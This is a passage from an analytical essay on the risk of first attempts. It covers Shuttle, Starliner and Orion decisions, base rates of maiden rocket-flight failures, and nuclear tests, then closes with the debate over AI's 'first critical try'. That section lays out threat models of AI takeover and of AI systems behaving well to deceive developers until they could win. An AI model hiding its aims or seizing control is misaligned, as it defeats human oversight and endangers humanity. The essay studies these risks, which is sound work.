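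This weakens the case for an uncrewed first flight in one respect. Such a flight would have revealed the pressure wave, the flap error and the weak tiles with nobody on board, but it probably would not have led NASA to fix the booster joints or the falling foam, since two dozen crewed flights did not. The second launch would then have been nearly as dangerous as the first.

But replacing STS-1 with an uncrewed flight would have spared two astronauts a 1 in 12 risk of death, saving one sixth of a life on average. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was worth the cost of automating the landing. The managers could hardly weigh it properly while they believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, and the astronauts could not give fully informed consent to a danger that their employer had misjudged so badly. The decision may have been defensible, but the safe landing does not change the fact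 that it was based on a bad estimate.

### Buran, Starliner and Orion

The Soviet Union made the opposite choice for Buran, its winged orbiter. On 15 November 1988, Buran took off without a crew, circled the Earth twice and landed automatically on a runway in Kazakhstan. This showed that such a craft could make its first flight without a crew, though Soviet engineers had started later and had seven years of Shuttle flights to study. Buran never flew again. One success in one flight gives a lower bound of only 5% on reliability, by the same arithmetic as for the Saturn V, so we can't tell whether Buran's crews would have been safer than the Shuttle's.

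Boeing's Starliner capsule is a stronger argument for leaving the crew off a first flight. On its first orbital flight, in December 2019, its clock was about 11 hours off because it had read the wrong time from its rocket. It fired its thrusters when it should not have, used too much propellant and could not reach the International Space Station. While it was still in orbit, engineers looked for similar mistakes and found a software error that could have made the capsule collide with its service module after the two separated. They corrected it before the capsule returned.

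NASA officials said astronauts could have taken over when the clock went wrong, and they may well be right. A crew would have been less likely to notice the second fault before it hurt them. Boeing flew another uncrewed test in May 2022, which reached the station even though some thrusters failed. When two astronauts finally flew in June 2024, several thrusters failed again and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. The uncrewed flights had exposed serious faults, but Boeing and NASA had not fully understood the thruster problem before they put people on board.

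NASA faced a similar question about Orion, the capsule for its Artemis flights to the Moon. Orion's first lunar flight, which carried no crew, ended in December 2022, and inspectors found that charred material had broken away from the heat shield in more than a hundred places. Two years later, NASA announced that gas had built up inside the material faster than it could escape and had cracked it. Engineers had reproduced the cracking on the ground. The shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, was already attached to its capsule. NASA decided to keep it and change the re-entry path so that the shield would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracks.

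This decision was better supported than the decision to put a crew on STS-1, because an uncrewed flight had exposed the fault and ground tests had reproduced it. But the remedy was a new trajectory that would first be fully tested with four people on board. The remedy was therefore an extrapolation from analysis, like the Shuttle's hypersonic forecasts. The best check on that analysis is to compare the damage to the recovered shield with NASA's prediction. The crew's safe return would be much weaker evidence, because the first capsule also came down intact despite the fault in its shield.

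## Estimating the odds beforehand: the record of maiden flights

NASA's managers could have compared their figure of 1 in 100,000 for STS-1 with the record of earlier first launches. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) lists the first orbital attempt of each family of rockets. Of the 26 first attempts made before the Shuttle flew, 12 failed outright. Losing a rocket does not always mean losing a crew, and NASA had more experience than most of the builders on the list. But believing the managers' figure still required a very good reason to think the Shuttle was so different.

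A base rate is how often attempts in a given class, called the reference class, have succeeded. It gives a starting estimate for the next attempt, and choosing the class is the hard part. Published failure rates for maiden flights, the first launches of new vehicle types, range from about 10% to about 80%, mainly because they are based on different reference classes.

### What each count includes

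Day wanted to correct the belief that new rockets usually blow up on their first flight. He found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn’t the whole story*, replied a week later that more than a third of the successful rockets came from missiles or rockets that had already flown. The Atlas B succeeded on its first flight, for example, but the Atlas A missile before it had needed three tries. Without the nine rockets Hill marked, the success rate falls from 52% to 41%. That overcorrects, because Hill marked only successes, and at least one failure, Thor Able, also used an existing missile as its first stage.

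The Space Review's *First flight facts* counts 14 failures in 29 maiden flights of space rockets since 1980. It excludes rockets directly derived from others, as well as all earlier flights, since hardly anyone knew how to build a space rocket in the early years. A flight that leaves a working satellite in a poor orbit counts as a failure.

Seradata, which keeps a commercial launch database, reported in *Analysis and Data* (2013) that 11 of 22 brand-new rockets launched since 1990 had failed on their maiden flights. Only three of the ten that first flew after 1999 had failed, which Seradata took as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable. Ten flights were too few to show this, because even with a true failure rate of 50%, three or fewer would fail about 17% of the time. The lower failure rate also did not last. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, which uses the same database,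 reports 18 failures in 40 maiden flights since 2010, though its table lists only 39 rockets.

The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts the reliability of American national security launches, describes 11 small rockets on their first flights, of which "four and seven succeeded". The word "failed" must be missing after "four", so the failure rate is 4 in 11.

The lowest failure rate comes from NASA, where Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found 15 failures in 151 launches. They counted first and second flights together and included only American rockets whose developers already had at least five successful launches. They also counted a rocket as new if it had a different upper stage or arrangement of boosters, so nearly thirty versions of the Delta appear separately.

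For comparison, *An Assessment of Launch Failures from 1989* (Dinkel and Hark, 2017) found that about 6% of all orbital launches failed. In 2024, eight of 259 attempts failed, or about 3%, according to Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*. The table also includes counts from a safety handbook by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States.

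| Source | Period | Flights counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1957 to early 2006 | First of each rocket family | 21 of 48 (23 with partial successes) | 44% (48%) |
| The Space Review | 1980 to March 2002 | First of each rocket not directly derived from another | 14 of 29 | 48% |
| Seradata | 1990 to 2013 | First of each brand-new rocket | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| Slingshot | 2010 to March 2025 | First of each new rocket | 18 of 40 | 45% |
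| The Aerospace Corporation | To 2019 | First of each small American or European rocket | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| FAA, new developers | 1980 to 2008 | First of each new rocket | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| FAA, experienced developers | 1980 to 2008 | First of each new rocket | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Cross and Vesely | 1980 to 2017 | First two of each new or modified American rocket, experienced developers | 15 of 151 | 10% |
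| Dinkel and Hark | 1989 to October 2017 | All orbital launches | 142 of 2,309 | 6% |

### Experience, newness and size

A developer's experience makes the biggest difference. The Space Review gives failure rates of 73% for newcomers and 33% for experienced companies, which works out at 8 of 11 and 6 of 18. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives 8 of 11 and 5 of 18 for almost the same period. The FAA focuses on danger to people on the ground, so the extra failure was probably a flight that disappointed its customer without endangering anyone.

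In the FAA's later count, the gap between newcomers and experienced developers is unlikely to be due to chance. If experience made no difference, newcomers would have 13 or more of the 20 failures only about once in 650 times. Newcomers failed more often at each of the first three stages, not just at one difficult step. About 40% of their rockets that reached a given stage failed there, compared with 8 to 14% for experienced developers.

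Experience is partly a stand-in for other things, such as money, test stands and proven engines. An example in the FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* splits new operators by whether they had built a rocket before and whether their engine was brand new. The worst group failed in 10 of 14 cases. The other two groups had failure rates of 15% and 19%, too close to justify separate classes. The overall failure rate in the example is 28%, far below the older figures for newcomers, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

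How new the rocket is matters almost as much. The FAA's handbook treats a modified rocket as new if the changes more than double its performance, whereas Cross and Vesely also count rockets with much smaller changes as new. Their 10% is a sensible starting point for a new version of a proven rocket, but it would be badly misleading for a company's first rocket.

The evidence on size is weaker. According to the Aerospace Corporation, medium rockets have been more reliable than small or heavy ones. But small rockets often come from new companies, so an estimate that adjusts for both size and experience may count the same disadvantage twice.

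The FAA circular also notes that developers who launch early and learn from failures fail more at first than developers who try to remove every weakness beforehand. SpaceX's Starship shows why this approach is hard to score. AP's *SpaceX’s supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* reports that the rocket first reached orbit in 2026, on its 14th full-scale launch. Its first launch, in 2023, ended in an explosion. But none of the first 13 flights was meant to orbit the Earth, so counting only orbital attempts would give Starship a success on its first try.

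### The debuts of 2025 and 2026

New Glenn, a heavy rocket, reached orbit on its first launch in January 2025, but its booster was lost during its landing attempt. Blue Origin, which built it, had never launched anything to orbit before, although it had years of experience with a smaller suborbital rocket.

Spectrum, a rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace, flew for about 30 seconds in March 2025 before its safety system shut off the engines and it fell into the sea. Isar's chief executive called the flight "a great success". By that generous standard, nearly every failure in the table would count as a success. Space Daily's *Europe has launched satellites aboard its own rockets for decades* (2026) reports that the second Spectrum reached orbit on 5 September 2026 and released five satellites.

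Two other first flights in 2025 fit the usual pattern. Eris, the first orbital rocket of the Australian company Gilmour Space, crashed within seconds of liftoff in July. In December the new Zhuque-3 of the Chinese company LandSpace, which had reached orbit before, also reached orbit, but its booster was lost in a landing attempt. These four flights are too few to change any of the rates.

### Why calculated odds look too good

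The FAA's handbook warns that probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate a rocket's risk from its parts, have typically made new rockets look too safe. In its hypothetical example, an analysis of the subsystems puts a new rocket's chance of failure below 5%, while the record of new developers suggests about 75%.

Cross and Vesely explain that these assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, whose builders have already found its worst faults in flight and corrected them. The assessments leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, assembly mistakes, and faults that appear only when the whole system runs. An average rocket's true chance of failure on its first flight can be ten times the figure for the mature vehicle. NASA researchers who studied past failures also found that the main root causes were faulty human interactions, not unreliable components.

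The first Ariane 5 failed in June 1996, even though its developer was experienced. The rocket reused guidance software from the Ariane 4, which flew a different path. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number grew too large for the software to handle. The backup guidance unit shut down, and the main unit, which ran the same software, shut down moments later for the same reason. Both units were running their software as written, so multiplying two small hardware failure rates would have wrongly made a double failure look almost impossible.

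Cross and Vesely don't discard the calculation. They combine it with the historical record:

*p* = (1 − *f*) × *p*₀ + *f* × *p*ₑ,

where *p*₀ is the calculated chance of failure for a mature vehicle, *p*ₑ is the historical chance for an early flight, and *f* falls from 1 to 0 as the developers show that they have removed the early faults. With a *p*₀ of 1%, a *p*ₑ of 13% and an *f* of one half, the estimate is 7%.

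The weak point is *f*, because its value is a matter of judgement. Cross and Vesely would allow an excellent programme of testing and inspection to count for as much as ten successful flights, which cuts the first-flight risk in their example from 13.4% to 1.3%. They call for the reasons for such credit to be documented, but give no evidence that any ground programme has deserved that much. The igniter lines on Apollo 6 failed even though they had passed ground tests harsher than flight in every respect but one.

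### From the second flight to the tenth

Reliability-growth models estimate how the risk falls as a rocket flies and its builders correct faults. Cross and Vesely's estimates for a rocket with no failures so far closely follow the formula 0.147/(*n* + 1.09), where *n* is the number of flights. The starting estimate carries about as much weight as one flight, so the rocket's own record soon outweighs it.

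The FAA's handbook warns that this approach can give estimates that are too low for a new rocket with an unbroken run of successes. It recommends adding one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights to the real record. A rocket with *r* failures in *n* flights then has an estimated chance of failure of

(*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The FAA's 2005 guide gets similar figures by taking the middle of a statistical range.

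| Flights so far, all successful | Cross and Vesely | FAA guide | One imaginary failure in two flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 28% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 7% | 8% |

The two approaches give estimates that differ by a factor of about six. Cross and Vesely start with experienced American developers, who rarely failed, while the FAA's method doesn't account for the type of developer and tends to produce cautious estimates.

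The flights in Seradata's and Slingshot's tables provide a rough check. Counting each rocket once, 3 of 20 second flights failed when the first had succeeded, and 10 of 23 failed when the first had failed. So the result of a first flight helps a good deal in predicting the next. Thirteen rockets flew a third time after two successes, and one of those flights failed. That failure rate, about 8%, is between the two estimates, but one failure in 13 is compatible with either.

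Some of this improvement comes from fixing faults, and some from selection. A successful flight is evidence that the rocket was sound all along, so its next flight is more likely to succeed even if nobody changes anything. The worst rockets also stop flying, which removes them from later failure rates. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) describes two companies that together raised over $1.8 billion and abandoned their rockets after one unsuccessful flight each. The Space Review's 33% failure rate for newcomers' third flights covers only the companies that got that far.

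Not every rocket improves steadily. Firefly's Alpha failed on its sixth flight, in April 2025, and by March 2026 only three of its seven flights had fully succeeded (Dinner 2026, *Firefly Aerospace's Alpha rocket reaches orbit on 1st launch since explosive accidents*). The Space Review found that for at least their first eight flights, new rockets as a group fail at least twice as often as the average launch.

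### A worked estimate

Suppose a company has reached orbit with a small rocket and is about to launch a larger one with new engines and tanks.

1. Slingshot's count of new rockets since 2010 gives a failure rate of 18 in 40, or 45%. With so few flights, true rates between about 31% and 59% are reasonably compatible with the record (a 90% confidence range).
2. The company is experienced. The FAA's count for such developers is 7 in 24, or 29%, with a 90% range of 17% to 45%.
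3. Four more of those 24 flights went wrong in some way without ending early. A customer who needs an exact orbit might count these too, which raises the rate to 11 in 24, or 46%, with a range of 26% to 63%.
4. Cross and Vesely's 10% is too low a starting point, because most of the rockets in their count used proven engines and stages. If the company kept its old engines, the estimate should move some way towards 10%.

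So the company has roughly a 30% chance of losing the rocket, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from one in six to nearly one in two. This range reflects only the chance variation in a small sample, not the possibility that the company belongs in a different class.

For a company's first rocket, the same method gives a much higher probability of failure. The FAA's handbook works through an example based on the first two flights of new developers' rockets, where 20 of 26 flights failed. The middle estimate is 76%, but the handbook uses 85%, the top of a 60% confidence range. The higher figure is sensible for protecting people under the flight path, since overestimating the risk doesn't harm them. An investor deciding whether to fund the rocket would do better with the middle estimate.

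### First flights with a crew

Ten types of orbital spacecraft carried people for the first time between 1961 and 2024: Vostok, Mercury, Voskhod, Gemini, Soyuz, Apollo, the Shuttle, Shenzhou, Crew Dragon and Starliner. Only the Soyuz flight was fatal. Vladimir Komarov, its only crew member, died in April 1967 when the spacecraft's parachutes failed.

One fatal flight out of ten is compatible with a true risk anywhere from 0.5% to 39%, a range much too wide to test the reconstructed risk of 1 in 12 for STS-1. The ten flights are also the wrong comparison for the Shuttle, because the other nine types had all flown without a crew first.

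Those uncrewed flights helped only when managers took the results seriously. Before Komarov's flight, the Soviet Union had tried to launch three uncrewed Soyuz craft. One went out of control in orbit, one burned on the launch pad, and one came back with a hole in its heat shield. That record was far more relevant to Komarov's chances than the success of Vostok or Gemini.

### First nuclear tests

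Countries have done much better with their first nuclear tests than with their first rockets. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan all produced substantial explosions on their first attempts, although outside experts dispute the size of India's and Pakistan's. North Korea is the exception. In October 2006 it reportedly told China to expect about 4 kilotons, but American intelligence put the yield at less than one.

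If North Korea's test counts as a failure, one of the eight first nuclear tests failed. At the 45% failure rate of new rockets, eight attempts would produce at most one failure about 6% of the time, so that alone could be luck. But every country is a newcomer at its first nuclear test, and at the 81% failure rate of new rocket developers, the chance of at most one failure would be less than 1 in 10,000.

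This is partly because a bomb is easier to test in pieces than a rocket. Its builders can fire the explosives around harmless metal hundreds of times, as Los Alamos did before Trinity. A rocket's engines, tanks and guidance have to work together for eight or nine minutes, in conditions that no test stand fully reproduces.

A bomb can also fall further short of its predicted performance than a rocket can and still count as a success. A bomb that gives half its predicted yield has still worked, but a rocket that reaches only 95% of orbital speed falls back to Earth. By the second standard of success, working as predicted, the nuclear record would look much worse, since even Trinity's yield was several times the forecast.

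The eight countries were not really independent of one another, either. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the Trinity device, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Later countries at least knew that implosion worked. Governments also had strong reasons to wait until they were confident, because a failed test would waste scarce material and embarrass them in front of their rivals.

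The early failures at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, support this explanation. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, yielded only about 200 tons each, a small part of what the designers had expected, and the first left much of its steel tower standing. The United States had already exploded dozens of nuclear devices and had more experience than any other country, but Livermore was a young laboratory testing an unfamiliar design, which used uranium combined with hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen slows neutrons, which lets a smaller amount of uranium sustain a chain reaction. But slow neutrons also take longer to cause the next fission, so the bomb blows itself apart before much of the uranium has split. Livermore could risk failure because more tests were already planned.

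The list may make the record look slightly better than it was, because a government whose first underground test produced no nuclear explosion could say nothing about it. North Korea's poor result is public partly because the country had announced the test in advance.

### The attempts people remember

Rocket databases include the failures, which most people don't remember. Many people could name the Saturn V, but few could name Europa 1, Black Arrow or NOTSNIK, which are among the failures on Day's list.

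If a share *p* of first attempts succeed, and people are *m* times as likely to remember a success as a failure, the share of successes among the attempts they remember is

*mp*/(*mp* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose only 20% of first attempts succeed, but people remember successes ten times as often as failures. Then 71% of the attempts they remember will be successes, and someone who estimated the odds from famous examples would think success more likely than not.

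Chicago Pile-1, Trinity, the Saturn V and STS-1 are famous because they worked, so their success can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. They do prove that success is possible, and they show in detail how particular teams achieved it. Korzekwa acknowledges a similar selection bias in his collection of early technologies, which started from crowdsourced suggestions and favoured inventions whose progress was easy to measure. That bias may not favour successes, however, since many of his examples are first versions that worked badly.

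Even the databases miss some failures, because they include only projects that reached the launch pad. Kulu's survey lists 216 small launch vehicles, far more than have ever flown. The share of rocket projects that ever reach orbit is much lower than the share of maiden flights that succeed.

Selection also makes it hard to tell which precautions mattered, because the failed teams may have rehearsed as carefully as the successful ones. The N-1, the Soviet counterpart to the Saturn V Moon rocket, failed on its first launch in February 1969 and on all three later ones, each time while the first stage was burning. The Americans had fired each Saturn V first stage on the ground before flight. The Soviet engineers had no test stand for the N-1's first stage, so its 30 engines never ran together until launch. This suggests that the ground firings were valuable, but the N-1 also had less money and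 a later start, and these causes cannot be separated by comparing only two rockets.

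## Whether AI development contains an attempt that cannot be repeated

Soviet engineers could try again after the N-1 failed on its first launch, but nobody could try again after an AI system had permanently taken control from humanity. In the debate over AI, the "first critical try" is the first time humanity's survival depends on an AI system not choosing to take over. Few people in the debate deny that some failures of advanced AI would be final. The disagreement is about whether a first critical try has to happen, how likely it would be to fail, and how much developers can learn beforehand.

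### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky set out the argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He returned to it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. It has four premises:

1. Sooner or later, someone will run an AI system that could take control from humanity if it tried.
2. Experiments that people are sure to survive can only use systems too weak to do that.
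3. The first system strong enough will therefore run under conditions that nobody has tested. It will be more capable than earlier systems, it will have more options, and if it reasons correctly it will know that it could win.
4. If its alignment fails badly enough, nobody will be able to correct the mistake and try again.

So developers have to get alignment right the first time it really counts, with methods they could check only on weaker systems.

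In support of the first premise, Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that one cautious developer could not prevent the danger by holding back, because others would catch up. He thought several would have the same capability within about two years.

He illustrates the third premise with money. You can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten, because a thief can work out when stealing is worthwhile. The neutrons in Fermi's pile behaved the same way on both sides of the threshold, but an AI system with hidden aims would have a reason to behave differently once it could win.

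The four premises do not establish how likely failure is. Yudkowsky therefore adds that, in the history of engineering, people's early ideas for solving a poorly understood problem have usually failed when first used in earnest. He does not think alignment is impossible. He wrote in 2022 that if humanity could go back four years each time a disaster happened and start again, it would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

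### Viking 1, Mars Observer and what engineers refuse to build

Viking 1's engineers could not repair the lander in person, so they built it to accept new software by radio. A faulty update then cut the radio link. They tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that being able to correct errors does not make a project repeatable if an error can destroy that ability. Plans to retrain or switch off a misaligned AI have the same weakness, because a capable enough system might stop its developers from doing either.

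He uses Mars Observer as an example of extensive preparation that still wasn't enough. He thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without NASA's experience and grasp of the physics, but NASA still lost the probe despite these advantages and the eight years between approval and launch. He adds that AI developers understand the inner workings of their systems far less well than NASA understood the conditions in space.

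Yudkowsky chose both examples, and both are failures, so they can't show how often single tries fail. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed safely. Yudkowsky says space probes succeed more often than not.

Yudkowsky credits those successes largely to the choice of problem. He argues that competent engineers attempt only what they already understand well enough to expect it to work. A nuclear engineer would refuse to build a reactor with plain water as its only neutron absorber, because water also slows neutrons, operators can't move it in and out as quickly as a control rod, and it boils when the reactor overheats. An aerospace engineer would likewise refuse to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal, because science has no good theory of what the finished virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is the same kind of problem as the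 virus.

Chicago Pile-1 fits this description of engineering well, but the F-1 engine does not. Nobody could properly explain combustion instability, and Rocketdyne overcame it with about 2,000 tests on the ground, where an engine could explode without ending the programme. The F-1 shows that engineers can manage without a full theory if they can fail safely and often. Yudkowsky says developers cannot fail this way with a superintelligence.

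Critics often think he is asking for alignment to come from pure theory. He denies ever having asked for this and says mathematics cannot prove an AI safe, even in principle. He thinks people misread the mathematical papers his institute published around 2015. One reader of *Irretrievability* thought he had conceded too much, and argued that a careful project would still prove theorems about the most critical part of the code, as cryptographers do, and use experiments to check the assumptions behind them.

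### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The first premise depends on what would enable AI to take over. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI or group of AIs would succeed if it tried to take control from humanity. Once AIs are in that position, people are relying on what the AIs choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

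| Kind of advantage | What it means | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | The most realistic to avoid, by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist any one system |
| Coordinated | A group of AIs could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to guard against others |
| Correlated, short-term | Many AIs seeking power at about the same time would disempower humanity, even without a common plan | Harder still, because cutting off communication between AIs would not prevent it |
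| Correlated, long-term | The same, but spread over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and respond |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. That would be difficult if one system started far ahead or improved itself very quickly. Success could also give several AIs an advantage they could use together. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and if the two cooperated, people might have no defence left. Humans could do some of the guarding, as could simpler tools that don't pursue goals of their own, but Carlsmith still considers this dependence on AI worryingly hard to avoid.

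Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects superintelligent AIs to reach a bargain that leaves humans out. He also points out that a plan to have AIs restrain one another would itself have to work the first time.

AIs could seek power at the same time without conspiring. A war, a natural disaster or the sight of another AI making an attempt could suddenly give many of them a better chance of success.

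The boundary may also be blurred. A takeover attempt has some probability of success, so successive systems could each be a little more likely to succeed than the last, with no obvious first dangerous one. Developers might not know when they had reached a dangerous level, whereas Fermi could forecast to within about a layer when his pile would become critical.

Carlsmith also separates whether something is a critical try from how likely it is to fail. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, because the drinker would not survive a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that hardly anyone worries. People also sometimes get very complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the Moon landing and attributes such successes to earlier work in similar settings with lower stakes, such as Apollo 10. He thinks the core of the worry about AI is that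 developers can't do the same, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

One critic asked whether every extinction risk would count as single-try, since extinction is always irreversible. The most useful answer was that in a critical try, the attempt itself is likely to prevent another. Governments can try something else if a carbon tax does too little to slow global warming, but a misaligned superintelligence, once launched, may stop anyone from launching a better one.

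### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

The accusation is partly fair. Yudkowsky did write in his list that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he used much of the rest to explain why this information would probably not be enough. A reader who later compared the two texts called Christiano's version a mild exaggeration.

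Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from small models that show alignment failures and from trying to understand how AI systems work internally. He also thinks developers need not make one large leap from safe systems to dangerous ones, because they can keep training for alignment as the systems' intelligence gradually increases.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most clearly about deception. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well in order to mislead its developers, and that many other problems would appear only after this one. Christiano replies that researchers can study such deception in advance and, once they have solved it, go on to study the other problems. If they fail to solve it, he argues, the later problems hardly matter because they have already lost. This approach works only if researchers can tell an honest AI from one that has learned to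 deceive them better, and the two would look much the same.

Christiano also concedes that no plan available in 2022 was particularly likely to work without a great deal of revision. Humanity normally solves technical problems by fixing what fails, but he expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

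Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that talk of a first critical try played down the value of earlier trial and error. Yudkowsky's defenders objected four years later, in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. One said Marks's complaint was as unhelpful as telling a painter that selling paintings brings in money, when the painter had asked whether they would sell enough to pay this month's rent. This defender said Yudkowsky had always asked whether developers would learn enough, and had never said they would learn nothing.

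Marks then restated his view that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, so there will be critical tries. But he expects that chance to depend heavily on what people do with weaker AIs beforehand. People can study alignment on these weaker AIs, use them to strengthen the world's defences, and have them do some of the alignment research. He found nothing in Yudkowsky's essay that settled how much this preparation would help.

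Yudkowsky's main answer is that the change from weak AI to superintelligence will be far bigger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, and that even the smaller change was enough for Mars Observer to fail. He is probably right about the size, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether test results will still hold after it. Fermi's small piles were a good guide to a full-sized one, but NASA's ground tests of the Saturn V's igniter lines were misleading simply because the lines were surrounded by air. A test is useful if the conditions it leaves out don't affect the result, and judging whether they do requires some theory of what affects it.

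Gradual progress does not solve this by itself. One commenter gave the example of a nuclear bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs with a tenth and then a fifth of its yield would be reassuring only if someone could explain why the smaller explosions were informative about the larger one. For AI, someone would have to explain why a method that works on a system unable to take over should still work on one that can.

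### A single try for both sides

Yudkowsky also uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. In his account, French commanders expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster, and France fell before it could rebuild its defences. France had fought many battles and learned from the previous war, but it could not try again after its defence failed in this one.

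A reader pointed out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. In a contest, each side only has to do better than the other, so having a single try doesn't necessarily mean a low chance of success. It can even help the weaker side. If the stronger player wins 60% of individual games, they will win a best-of-five match about 68% of the time, so the weaker player is better off with a single game.

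An AI that wants to take over cannot safely practise in the real world either, because developers who catch it can shut it down. Its first serious attempt may therefore fail for the same reasons that people's first attempts do.

A failed takeover may be final for the AI that attempts it, but developers may build other AIs that could also try. Humanity could not recover from even one successful takeover. If each of ten independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. Later attempts would probably be less likely to succeed if people noticed the earlier ones, learned from them and were willing to slow down.

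### Rockets and steam engines

When the first full-scale Starship exploded in April 2023, Yudkowsky compared alignment to having to land that rocket safely on its first launch. Many people replied that SpaceX had never needed to do that. Nobody was on board, and launching early was a quick way to learn. The explosion was therefore weak evidence about what the company could have done if it had needed the first flight to succeed.

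One critic went further and accepted, for the sake of argument, that deploying powerful AI safely was exactly as hard as getting such a rocket right the first time. The important question is then how much extra it costs to avoid a failure. An extra 10% would be manageable, doubling the cost would be a serious problem, and multiplying it by ten would be a hard political problem. The explosion suggested only that avoiding every failure would have cost SpaceX at least 1% more, or maybe at least 10%, since otherwise the company might have done it. The critic guessed that doing without test launches would really cost much more than 10% extra, but he did not think this launch was meaningful evidence for that. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires assuming that alignment is much harder than rocketry, which is what the comparison was supposed to help show.

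Another commenter answered that reliability gets expensive quickly, and that cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% might take ten times the money and time. The critic thought this roughly plausible, but doubted that it mattered much for a launch that had been well over 90% likely to fail. He agreed that SpaceX would need experiments to have even a 50% chance of success on a first launch, but said it could still do them if the launch itself could not be repeated.

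But an organisation that deliberately accepts one kind of failure can still misjudge how far the damage will reach. The launch wrecked the pad and spread debris much farther than SpaceX had forecast, including into inhabited areas, and the FAA grounded Starship while it investigated.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had written that if developers only need to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and he does not expect them to fail. A 2026 reply grants this and uses a different analogy, which tries not to assume that alignment is hard. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. He left out brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and reportedly drove it into a wall. If any serious flaw in the first vehicle would kill its builder, even an easy problem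 could be fatal.

Similarly, an alignment method that worked on one model might need only a small correction for the next, but developers could lose control before they could make it. A company might also skip fairly easy safety work because a competitor was close behind. The writer roughly estimates a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

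This analogy shares some of the rocket analogy's weakness, because Cugnot could risk a crash. If he had expected a crash to kill him, he might have tried the vehicle at walking pace with a rope tied to the back, and discovered that he needed brakes. But people can forget to check something even when the stakes are high. NASA knew that the astronauts' lives depended on the Shuttle's stability, yet it found the dangerous gap in its sideslip tests partly by accident. The steam engine shows that an easy problem can still go wrong the first time, but a single example can't show how often careful people would miss something.

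### From one final failure to the odds of survival

There may also be more than one critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expects a series of AI generations, each building the next, and alignment could fail at any of them. Another commenter, who puts most of his hope in AIs taking over alignment research, said several moments could be critical: when the research is handed to AIs, when AIs could first seize control if they all conspired, and when they eventually build a superintelligence.

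If each of *n* independent tries has a chance *s* of going well, the chance that all of them go well is *s*ⁿ.

| Chance of failure on each try | One try | Two tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| One in three | 67% | 44% | 13% |

Kokotajlo would put the chance of success at about two thirds if there were only one critical try and developers were only as overoptimistic as people usually are about their projects. He expects more than one such try, enough to bring the overall chance below a half.

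Treating the tries as independent probably makes the later columns too pessimistic. Success on one try is some evidence that the methods are sound, just as a new rocket is less likely to fail on its second flight if its first succeeded. An aligned system could also help its developers align the next one. But if the methods share a hidden flaw that matters only at higher capability, early successes would be misleading.

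Someone can therefore accept all four of Yudkowsky's premises and still put the odds of survival almost anywhere in the table. Kokotajlo estimates an 80 to 90% chance of failure if companies race ahead on their current plans. His estimate also rests on their poor understanding of AI, their secrecy and, above all, competition, which he thinks would stop any of them from pausing for a year to test more carefully. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race. Much of his pessimism thus comes from how he expects companies to behave, which they could still change.

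## Whether theory and small-scale tests can predict a more capable AI

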